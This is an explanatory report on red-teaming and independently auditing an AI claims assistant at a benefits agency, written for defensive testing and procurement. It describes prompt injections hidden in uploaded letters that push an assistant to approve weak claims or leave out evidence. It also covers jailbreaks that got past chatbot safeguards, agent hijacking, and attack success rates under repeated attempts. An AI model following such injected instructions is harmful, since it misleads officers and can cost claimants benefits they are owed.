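Security testing of the whole system checks whether an attacker could gain something from the system as the agency runs it. Testers attack whatever an outsider can reach, including the upload page, the software that turns scans into text, the model, and the database behind it. The agency needs this kind of testing most, because a claimant who hides instructions in a medical letter attacks all of these parts together.

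Other testers check whether users can make a model produce harmful material that its developer tried to block. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in this way. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, its prompts triggered safeguards on all four platforms, but investigators got around them with common techniques. In less than 12 hours, each platform supplied information that could help someone plan a violent attack. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reported that GAO agreed it had run too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the platforms. The tests show that the safeguards can fail but not how often, and they reveal almost nothing about how an assistant handles benefit claims.

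Tests of dangerous capability measure how much a model could help an attacker if it cooperated fully. One such test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model can get in finding software weaknesses and showing that they are real. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon reached 87.4 percent of the capabilities on that test. The agency's security staff should treat that score as information about the tools their attackers may have.

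Public exercises recruit many people with varied backgrounds, often by offering prizes, to find kinds of failure that a small team would not think of. The Defense Department ran one for military medicine and announced the results on 2 January 2025, according to MeriTalk's *CDAO Identifies More Than 800 Medical AI Vulnerabilities*. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts compared three language models on two possible uses, summarising clinical notes and answering medical questions. They reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. Participants in an earlier exercise, in spring 2024, were paid for what they found (OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*).

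The note-summarising task is similar to the claims assistant's work, and a clinician may notice a dangerous omission that a security specialist would miss. But the 800 findings can't be treated as a failure rate, because the number depends on how many people took part, how long they tried and how the organisers counted duplicates.

### Who would attack the claims assistant

The team first turns the agency's list of attackers into a threat model, which describes each attacker's access and purpose in enough detail to test. The most likely attacker is a claimant or paid adviser, whose uploaded documents may contain a prompt injection. This person cannot see the assistant's draft and learns the result only when a decision letter arrives.

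Testers usually have more access than that, which affects what their results mean. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which participants controlled part of one document, message or web page that an agent would read. They could see the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The organisers therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are in a single turn. That is fair with respect to access, but a more skilled attacker with the same access might do better.

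In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of it. The benefits agency should include this condition in its threat model. A claims officer will notice something is wrong if a letter makes the assistant write nonsense, but probably not if the assistant produces an ordinary-looking summary and a recommendation to approve.

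MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the federal government, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue that helps red teams avoid overlooking attacks. It sorts attacks on AI systems by tactic (the attacker's goal at each stage) and technique (how the attacker pursues that goal), and includes case studies and countermeasures. In September 2025 it contained 15 tactics, 66 techniques and 33 case studies, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that a joint project with companies has since helped to add more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, and that MITRE now updates the catalogue monthly.

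For each attacker, the agency can go through the tactics and cross out techniques that need access the attacker lacks. ATLAS also grades the evidence for each technique, and a grade of "feasible" means only that the technique has worked in research. A team with little time can start with techniques from real incidents. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE analysed incidents involving OpenClaw, an agent that works without continuous human oversight, to identify the techniques attackers depend on.

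ATLAS doesn't estimate how likely a given attack is against a particular agency. It also covers only attacks that someone has already reported, so the team should ask experienced claims officers how people cheat now and whether the assistant would make cheating easier.

### Permission, people and a safe copy

Accessing a computer without authorisation can be a federal crime, and the agency can authorise attacks only on systems it controls. So it needs the vendor's written consent to attack a rented model, and perhaps the consent of the company that hosts the model. Without an agreement, the vendor may mistake the test for a real attack and suspend the agency's account. GAO's investigators triggered account suspensions, among other safeguards.

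A short written plan should name the systems, the dates, the permitted methods, the data testers may use, and the person who can stop the test. The team works on a separate copy of the assistant with the same model version, settings and surrounding software. It uses invented claimants so that no real person's records leak and no real decision changes. If the team uses an automated attacker, technicians should block that program's access to everything outside the test.

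The team needs someone who understands language models, someone who tests ordinary computer security, and a claims officer who can tell whether a changed sentence would affect a decision. At least some members should have had no part in building the assistant.

### Making attempts and scoring them

Red teams usually start by testing by hand, because a person can learn about the system from an odd answer. Automated attackers then try many more variations than people have time for. The team logs every attempt, including failures, so that it can calculate the success rate afterwards.

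It must also decide in advance what counts as success. Testers could take a file on which the assistant recommends refusal, add an injection to the medical letter, and count a success if the recommendation changes to approval. Since the assistant's answers vary, they should also run the unaltered file several times. If the recommendation changes to approval in 5 percent of those runs, an attack that succeeds 5 percent of the time has had no measurable effect. Testers should then give claims officers the drafts from successful attacks and count how many the officers accept.

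The choice of judge also changes the result. In the tests reported in *INFUSE* (2026), the average attack success rate was 19.6 percent when a language model judged the attacks and 15.4 percent when fixed rules were used. Dziemian and colleagues used both kinds of judge for most scenarios. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored whether the agent's message concealed the attack. The agency could do the same and have a person read the cases where the judges disagree.

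A low attack success rate can also be a sign of poor performance. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) tested agents doing legal work by planting attacks in the material they read. In one setup, the attacks succeeded 66.2 percent of the time against GPT-5.2 but only 30.9 percent against a model called OSS-120B, partly because OSS-120B could handle less text and missed the injected material. If the claims assistant ignores the last 20 pages of a long file, any injection there will fail, but the assistant will also miss the claimant's evidence on those pages. Testers should therefore check that the assistant can answer an ordinary question about the page that carries the attack.

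The same tests included attacks meant to make agents leave out a judge's documented conflict of interest, which succeeded up to 87.5 percent of the time. Such omissions are the greater worry for the benefits agency, because an officer who reads only the summary has no reason to look for what is missing.

The team then rates each success by the harm it could do, how easily the agency could reverse it, and how many other claims the same method would affect. The agency might set these limits before testing starts, with 100 test files and up to 200 attempts on each:

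| Attacker's goal | What counts as success | Severity | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| See another claimant's records | Any detail from another file appears in a draft | Critical | No successes |
| Get a weak claim approved | The recommendation changes from refusal to approval | High | Success on at most 1 file |
| Hide unfavourable evidence | The summary omits a fact that would change the decision | High | Success on at most 1 file |
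| Insert harmless text | The draft repeats a phrase the attacker chose | Low | No limit, but the team records the cause |

An average over all four goals would hide these differences in severity. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a January 2025 report on federal tests, makes the same point using five attacks. They succeeded 57 percent of the time on average, but their individual success rates varied widely, and they ranged from sending an innocuous email to stealing a user's largest files and demanding a ransom.

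### How many attempts an attacker gets

If an attack works with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that it works at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 1 percent, an attacker has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 95 percent chance in 300. A report that an attack "works 1 percent of the time" is therefore incomplete unless it also states how many attempts the attacker can make.

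Real attempts are not always independent. CAISI repeated its five attacks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. If every attempt had an independent 57 percent chance of success, practically all the attacks would have worked by then. Some attacks were evidently much less likely to succeed than the average suggests. The formula is useful for planning a test, but testers should report the success rates they observed at several different numbers of attempts.

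Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran an automated attacker against seven models in 100 invented scenarios. The strongest version of the attacker succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon in 13 percent of the scenarios within 150 attempts, and in 34 percent within 320. Argon was the most resistant of the seven models. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, a smaller model, the figures were 66 and 90 percent. Against the three openly available models, the attacker succeeded in at least 95 percent of scenarios within 150 attempts.

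The attacker's ability mattered as much as the budget. When the researchers ran the same attack with three weaker Gemini models, none succeeded against Argon within 150 attempts. An agency that had used one of those models as its attacker would have given Argon a perfect score.

These rates don't apply directly to a finished product, because the researchers had switched off the defences that Google places around its models. The attacker's goals were also mostly harmless actions, which a model may have less reason to refuse. In a smaller experiment, the researchers left the defences on and attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with a different model. The attack still succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 attempts.

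For the claims assistant, the agency should set an attempt budget well above the number of claims one person can file, because attackers can work in groups and practise on other models. A fraud ring with 300 claimants would have 300 attempts, and at a success rate of 1 percent it could expect three approvals. Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from their competition on other models. Attacks that had beaten the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, worked 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the others, though attacks on weak models rarely worked on strong ones. The agency should therefore assume that some claimants will arrive with an attack that has already worked elsewhere.

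### Success rates from the large competitions

Researchers from the security company Gray Swan AI and the UK AI Security Institute reported on the largest of these competitions in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Over about a month in spring 2025, almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models and were tested in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed repeatedly.

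That is about 3.4 percent of attempts. The organisers reported an average success rate of 12.7 percent because they divided by user sessions instead of attempts. They also selected successful attacks and tried them on 19 models. A single attempt with these attacks broke the rules in 20 to 60 percent of the scenarios, and with ten attempts the rate was close to 100 percent for most models. All these numbers are correct, so an agency comparing two products has to check that both vendors used the same denominator.

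Attacks that participants typed directly to the agent succeeded 5.7 percent of the time, compared with 27.1 percent for attacks in material the agent read from elsewhere. This difference is the most relevant result for the claims assistant, because uploaded letters are material from elsewhere.

In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 newer models. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants still beat Opus in 13 of 37 scenarios. Successes against every model kept accumulating at a roughly steady rate, so participants had not run out of attacks that worked.

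CAISI, which helped with the analysis, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that such comparisons can help users choose a model, but the organisers warn that participants spread their effort unevenly and that the rates don't measure security in real use. The difference between rates of 0.5 and 8.5 percent is a good reason to prefer one model over another, but neither rate predicts how many fraudulent claims will get past the assistant.

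Red-team results also go out of date quickly. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan repeated the competition several times between late 2025 and August 2026. Kurakin and colleagues report that by autumn, attacks from the competition succeeded less than 1 percent of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. Their automated attacks on Argon show that the problem was still unsolved.

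### What a clean result supports

Testers choose which attacks to try, and a real attacker will choose others. Red-team attempts are therefore not a random sample of what will arrive later, unlike the agency's 2,995 test files. Even if 300 attacks all fail, that does not show that fewer than 1 percent of later attacks will succeed.

CAISI's January 2025 tests show how misleading that inference could be. The centre, then called the US AI Safety Institute, tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AgentDojo, a public set of simulated office tasks. The strongest existing attack hijacked the agent 11 percent of the time. Red teamers from the US and UK institutes then used some of the tasks to develop new attacks against the same model, and tested them on tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. The 11 percent figure was accurate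 for the existing attack, but a determined attacker would have looked for a stronger one.

Random sampling can still support a narrower claim about the injection tested, but not about any other. If the agency puts one fixed injection into 299 randomly chosen files and it never works, the agency can say with 95 percent confidence that this injection works on fewer than 1 in 100 such files.

The assurance case should describe the red team's effort as well as the result. For example, the agency could write that four testers with a claimant's access spent 20 working days and made 20,000 automated attempts without getting a weak claim approved. A reviewer can then judge whether a fraud ring would try harder.

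### Repairs and fresh attacks

Before repairing anything, the team should work out how many different weaknesses it has found. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained copies of a small model on attacks from two automated tools. One tool had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282, but unfamiliar attacks hijacked the copy trained on the larger set in up to 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other copy. The researchers partly blame repetition, since the tools tended to reword a few tricks that already worked.

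The test was small, with only forty tasks, and the researchers deliberately picked tasks on which the model was weak. But the pattern appeared in three of their four setups. A vendor that reports fixing thousands of successful attacks should also be able to say how many distinct techniques those attacks used.

The retest needs three sets of files. The original attacks show whether the repair fixed the known weakness. New attacks, written by people who know about the repair and are trying to get around it, show whether it only blocked particular wording. Ordinary files show how much the repair harms honest claimants. In the same experiments, a filter that discarded suspicious documents stopped most attacks, but under one attack the agent using it finished the user's task only about 16 percent of the time. If the claims assistant discarded every letter that looked suspicious, some claimants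 would lose evidence supporting their claims.

### Red teaming for show

Critics of red teaming say it can be done for show and change nothing. An organisation invites people to attack its system, announces how many problems they found, and launches on the date it had already planned. It may also have excluded the most likely attack from the exercise. Some of this suspicion could apply to the Defense Department's medical exercise. Its total of 800 findings is easier to publicise than a list of repairs, and a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the exercise complemented the department's efforts to speed up the adoption of generative AI.

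The department also planned to turn the exercise's results into test datasets for evaluating later products, as Fox reported in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*. That is useful even if nobody based a deployment decision on the findings, but it doesn't replace a test that can stop a launch. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urges the department to set standard safety thresholds for procurement and to carry out red teaming before deployment.

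The benefits agency can answer the criticism by setting the pass criteria before the first attempt and having the official who will approve the launch sign them. Every finding above low severity gets an owner, a deadline and a retest, and stays on a list until someone closes it or the official accepts the risk in writing. The agency also publishes the scope of the test, including which attackers and parts of the system the team left out, how long the team worked and what access it had.

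An agency can publish the scope of its red teaming without helping attackers. GAO described its scenarios, the time its tests took and the limits of its conclusions, but withheld the prompts and methods that got past the safeguards.

Fixed criteria give a manager who wants to launch on time a reason to hire a weak red team or give it too few attempts. The agency should therefore fix a minimum level of effort as well as the limits on how often attacks may succeed. The test should also include at least one attack that has already worked on a similar, older system. If the team cannot reproduce that attack on the older system, its failure to break the claims assistant is very weak evidence that the assistant is secure.

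## Who does the testing and how independent they are

A manager who wants to launch the claims assistant on schedule can pick friendly testers as easily as an undemanding test. Four kinds of organisation could test the assistant, and each lacks something the benefits agency needs:

| Tester | Access | Skill | Interest in the result | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor | The whole model, but claim files only if the agency sends them | Knows the model well and benefit law poorly | Wants the sale | Whatever it chooses, unless the contract requires more |
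| The agency | Files, officers and appeals, but usually only the model's answers | Knows claims well and often has few AI specialists | Wants a reliable tool, but may have promised savings | Its own results, within privacy law and the contract |
| A government centre | Models that developers agree to share | Measures what models can do, mainly in areas such as cybersecurity | Sells nothing, but depends on politicians for money and leadership | Whatever its superiors and its agreements allow |
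| An outside auditor | Whatever the client grants | Knows test methods and has to learn the agency's work | Wants fees and future access | Depends on its contract |

### The vendor and the agency

The vendor can find many faults that nobody else could, because it can run the model as often as it likes, switch off its filters and look at its training data. It can also choose not to disclose those faults. Developers usually publish a "system card" with test results when they release a model, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) found that these cards can give few details of how the developer got the results.

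Few outsiders could repeat the vendor's work. According to *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026), private owners hold nearly 80 percent of the world's AI computing power, and nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector.

Only the agency can test the assistant on real claims with real officers, but the people who grade the drafts may work for the manager who promised the launch. Even the independent reviewer of the impact assessment may see only a summary of the tests.

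Suppose the agency's graders find no serious errors in 2,995 drafts, and an outsider rereads 299 of them and agrees. The agency claims that fewer than 1 in 1,000 drafts contain a serious error, but the outsider's check supports only a claim of fewer than 1 in 100 among the approved drafts. To confirm the agency's claim, the outsider would have to reread all 2,995.

A check that takes less work is to have the outsider mix in 59 drafts with planted errors, without telling the graders or their manager which ones they are. If the graders catch all 59, the agency can be 95 percent confident that they catch at least 95 percent of errors like those. Allowing for the errors they might miss raises the upper bound on the assistant's error rate from 1 to about 1.05 in 1,000. At 12 files a day and two readings each, the extra drafts take about ten officer-days.

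### Why a test of the model does not settle how the assistant performs

A government centre or outside auditor will usually test a general model, such as the one the claims assistant is built on. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, warn of "abstraction errors", in which someone examines one part correctly but draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. Two of the four kinds they describe matter most to the benefits agency.

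Configuration drift is a change to a model's standing instructions, its filters, the records it can search or the tools it can use. Such a change can make the same model behave differently. The vendor might truthfully tell the agency that the model hasn't changed since the government tested it, even though the assistant now retrieves 20 pages of each file instead of 50.

Safe components can make an unsafe system. Suppose the scanning software reads every figure in a pay record correctly but drops the column with the months. The model then summarises the figures accurately in the order it receives them, and the officer sees a claimant whose income appears to be rising when it is falling. The scanner and the model would each pass if tested separately. Conversely, Brundage and colleagues point out that strong controls around a model with worrying abilities can keep the risk low.

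Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that expanding a test from a model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds sources of variation at each step.

Testers also need to check the steps an agent takes, not just its final result. In *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at Berkeley, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. Testers used to check only whether the final booking was right, and could miss a serious mistake along the way. If the claims assistant gains the power to request records, it could ask the wrong employer about a claimant's health and still make a correct recommendation.

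A general test is still useful for ruling out a model, such as one that readily obeys instructions hidden in documents.

### The government's testing centre

CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that evaluates advanced models, works through voluntary agreements with developers. The first two, signed in August 2024, gave it access to major OpenAI and Anthropic models before and after release. The centre had reportedly completed about 40 evaluations by May 2026. Hatheway notes that it largely concentrates on national security risks, so the benefits agency would learn little about medical letters even from a complete set of its results.

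The centre's agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys technology for much of the government, is closer to ordinary agency work. GSA runs USAi, a platform where agencies can try out various models. According to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*, the centre agreed in March 2026 to help GSA evaluate models, choose and interpret benchmarks, and test "within real federal workflows". The two also plan guidelines and checklists for other agencies. GSA didn't answer FedScoop's questions about its current evaluation methods or whether it will publish the assessments. An agency could plan tests with only a finished checklist, but it would need to see the underlying results before citing them in an assurance case.

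CAISSI also relies on industry for some of its tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used harmlessly or harmfully. The government chose the subject and Scale AI built the test. When Scale tested about 30 models, they usually answered even the questions they had recognised as potentially dangerous. Scale keeps the questions private so that developers can't train on them, and its head of policy says the government must interpret the results. The partnership gives a small centre more tests than it could write alone. But Meta, which develops its own models, bought a 49 percent stake in Scale in 2025, so the government should find out who at the company can see the questions.

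On 2 June 2026 the president signed an executive order on testing AI systems before release. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, explains that the National Security Agency decides whether a system is advanced enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then submit those systems for government review before release, which leaves time to fix any flaws.

Klare sees the order as a move towards caution, because the administration had set out to dismantle such oversight. Hatheway, writing in May about an early report of the plan, objected that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight. Submission is voluntary, which supports her objection, although a developer that learns of a serious flaw has its own reasons to fix it. Tucker (2026) reports in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* that many details of the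 new process were still confidential in August. The benefits agency may therefore gain from a safer model without being able to see any evidence that it is safer.

### CAISSI's money, leadership and independence

The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If that budget were divided among the roughly 430 high-impact uses that agencies declared for 2025, it would provide about $23,000 for each and leave nothing for testing new models.

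The centre has also lacked stable leadership. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since served as acting director. By August, Congress was asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on the safety of certain AI systems.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISSI's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary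 had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre. These accounts rest largely on anonymous sources, and the White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre.

Critics fear that officials could alter or tone down findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, sees a wider shift towards treating model safety as a national security matter, which favours secrecy and neglects privacy, consumer protection and civil rights. A benefits agency has most reason to worry about harms in those three areas.

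Others expect the centre to gain prominence, and perhaps money, from being close to the president. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown why the centre's leaders should be closer to the people who make decisions about AI. This argument has some merit, because a tester with $10 million, no permanent director and no influence may change nothing even if it is independent.

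None of these reports identifies an altered finding, but while the centre publishes nothing, outsiders couldn't tell if one had been altered. Publishing regularly would address much of the criticism, whoever the staff report to. The centre could leave out anything that would help an attacker, as GAO did with its chatbot tests.

Congress could also give the centre more resources and add other testers. On 13 October 2026 Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Kratsios and to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads the president's new AI task force. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*, they asked the administration to make sure CAISSI has enough money and expertise to keep up with new models. They also want the Energy Department and the national laboratories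 to be able to test advanced models independently for serious national security risks, and qualified outside testers to add to that work.

A letter from two senators does not change any budget, but having several testers under different management would make it harder for any one official to suppress a result. Clayton's task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027, and its proposals could change the centre's position again.

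### The Pentagon's test office and the auditors of process

The Defense Department has had an independent test office since 1983, when Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. The armed services run most of the tests. Officers who want a new weapon do not have the final say on whether it works, because the director approves the test plans for major programmes and reports the results to the defense secretary and Congress.

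In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated other work, and he expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year. They left far fewer people to question a weak test plan or an optimistic account of the results, though the amount of testing did not fall by half because the services still run the tests. AI adds to the office's work because every retrained model may need another test, and a year after the cuts the president ordered national security agencies to adopt AI faster.

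Civilian agencies have no equivalent office. Inspectors general and GAO mostly audit process, checking whether an agency did what it was supposed to do. An inspector general works within one agency, has a legal right to its records, and reports to Congress as well as to the agency's head. At the benefits agency, an inspector general could check whether managers set the pass criteria before testing, whether the 2,995 files really were a random sample, and whether anyone fixed the weaknesses the red team found. GAO published an accountability framework for AI in 2021, with questions for auditors on governance, data, performance and monitoring. The benefits agency can use the framework to find gaps in its records before an auditor does.

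These audits usually come after deployment, when an unsound recommendation may already have caused someone to lose their benefits. A clean audit shows only that the agency followed a sound process, and the assistant could still be inaccurate. GAO departed from its usual work in 2026 when it covertly tested four chatbots.

GAO belongs to the legislative branch, so the president does not direct its audits. Inspectors general have less protection. President Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. A federal judge later found that he had broken the law by not giving Congress the required notice, but did not reinstate them.

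### Outside auditors and the White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) summarises its four layers. Each company promises to:

1. monitor its models during training and deployment, and prevent them from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems;
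2. give an internal team the job of checking those controls and fixing problems;
3. have an independent external auditor assess whether the controls work;
4. appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee all this and receive the reports.

The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". It names no common auditor or test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so each company can choose its own. The companies will meet to agree on standards, and Crowell & Moring warns that this may raise antitrust concerns. The administration has not explained how it will monitor compliance.

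The Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive, Amazon's founder and executives from Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign. All three companies supply the federal government. The claims assistant's vendor may also be a smaller firm that builds on a signatory's model, and the promised audit would then cover the model's developer but not the vendor. The auditor reports to the developer's board, so the benefits agency might never see the result unless its contract provides for that.

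Some of these promises may become law. Crowell & Moring notes that Illinois already requires safety audits, California has created a process for validating AI auditors, and Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which includes independent evaluation.

An auditor's access depends largely on the company it is checking. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures what models can do in biology, five business days to test its Astra model before release, but SecureBio got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard among evaluators, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment and disclosed the shortfall, so readers can judge how much weight to give its findings. Without a common rule on disclosure, other evaluators could leave such facts out.

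Evaluators with more access to a company can also have closer ties to it. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They should see far more than SecureBio did in four days, but Accenture also has a business arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, takes no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free use of their products and access to unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with them. It has also disclosed that some of its staff have close personal relationships with the companies' employees.

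*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) compares the danger that fees pose to evaluators' independence with the case of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and overlooked signs of fraud. The comparison is fair as a warning about fees, though nobody has shown that an AI evaluator has done anything similar.

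Banning every connection between auditors and the people they check would leave few qualified auditors. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British systems assurance consultancy, told NPR that experts' careers will probably have crossed with those of the people they check. Changing who chooses and pays the auditor is more practical. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes an independent body to accredit evaluators and provide funding. The benefits agency can apply the same idea by hiring its own auditor instead of accepting one the vendor has paid, and by agreeing in advance that the auditor may publish an unfavourable result.

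### Four levels of assurance

An audit described as independent can involve four days of questioning a model or four years inside a company. Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in January 2026 to distinguish such cases. The levels apply to a developer's safety and security, and each builds on the access given at the level below.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor might conclude | What could still escape notice |
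|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Answers from several versions of a model, with safety filters on and off, over a few weeks or months; some internal documents | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with novel cyberattacks | Abilities that only skilled prompting brings out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Part of the model's internal workings, samples of logs, past incidents and interviews with staff, over several months or more | The developer's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rules this time | Problems in systems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
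| AAL-3, high | All models, training data and major decisions as they happen, over several years | The developer has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Collusion between several parties; tampering with the monitoring equipment |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections, with several separate audit teams | The developer kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new methods of evasion |

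An auditor at AAL-1 accepts most of the company's statements on trust, and at AAL-2 relies mainly on direct evidence. Audits at these two lower levels can reveal mistakes and carelessness but are unlikely to reveal determined deception. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company has to pay for the audit.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with what they call very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. At those prices, CAISI's annual budget would cover 16 to 33 AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 only AAL-1 was ready for use. Brundage and colleagues expected AAL-2 to be feasible by the middle of the year, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 no earlier than 2027. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced models in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. SecureBio's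 four days fell well short of the time that even an AAL-1 audit normally takes.

Several contributors to the proposal work for organisations that evaluate models, including METR and Apollo Research, and would probably gain work if governments adopted it. Nobody has shown, either, that AAL-2 audits catch more faults in practice than AAL-1 audits. The benefits agency can still use the scheme now by asking any vendor that claims an independent audit how long it lasted, what the auditor could see and which of the company's statements the auditor checked.

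An AAL-2 audit would help with one doubt in the agency's assurance case, that the vendor might replace the model without notice. At AAL-2, auditors check that the model they examined is the one the company has deployed, partly by comparing statistical patterns in the two models' output. Brundage and colleagues also want every audit finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when one of them changes. If the vendor updated the model in March, the agency would know it could no longer rely on an audit from January.

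## What must be written down and what the vendor must disclose

The benefits agency can tell that an audit from January has lapsed only if someone recorded which model the auditor examined, and the same is true of the agency's own test results. The agency can write some of these records itself, but for others it depends on the vendor and on what the contract requires the vendor to hand over.

### Eight records

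| Record | Purpose | What a usable one contains |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset datasheet | Judging whether data suits a task | Source of the data, who or what is missing from it, how people cleaned and labelled it, unsuitable uses |
| Model card | Choosing a model | Version, intended and unsuitable uses, outline of the training data, test results for different kinds of input |
| System card | Understanding the product built around a model | Standing instructions, filters, tools, searchable records, known risks |
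| Component list | Checking whether a newly discovered flaw affects the system | Name, version and supplier of every model, dataset, software library and outside service |
| Test report | Supporting a claim about the system | The claim, pass criteria, sample, settings, grading rules and all results |
| Impact assessment | Deciding whether the benefits justify the risks | Purpose, data quality, effects on people, costs, the official who accepts the risk |
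| Inventory entry | Informing the public that the agency uses the system | Purpose, stage of development and high-impact status, in plain language |
| Change log | Matching each draft to the version that produced it | Date, change, reason, approver and tests repeated |

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018) proposed documenting datasets with datasheets like those that accompany electronic components. If the vendor adjusts the assistant using the agency's old claims, the datasheet should record that the files came from closed cases and that claims still under appeal are missing.

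*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, asked developers to report results separately for different groups of people and different conditions. A single accuracy figure would hide a model's weakness on handwritten forms, for example.

The vendor may have built the assistant on another company's model. That company's system card will describe the model as it runs with the company's own filters and tools, and will not cover how the assistant searches a claim file. The vendor or the agency therefore has to write a system card for the assistant.

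The component list and change log become useful when something breaks. Suppose the supplier of the scanning software announces that one version drops columns from some pay records. The component list shows the agency that the assistant uses that software, and the change log shows that the faulty version ran for ten working days in March. The agency then has to recheck about 8,000 files instead of the year's 200,000.

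### A label for the claims assistant

The NSCAI suggested that groups of experts explore labels stating the narrow task for which developers designed and tested a system. It also wanted records of the training data, the test data and the test methods, and requirements for retesting when an agency uses the system in a different setting. For the claims assistant, such a label could fit on one page. All the entries here are invented:

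| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Drafts a summary and a recommendation for English-language claims; a claims officer decides |
| Outside the limits | Claims in other languages; claims from dying people, which go straight to an officer; claims under a law passed after the test |
| System tested | Release 3.1; the attached file gives the model version, standing instructions and search settings |
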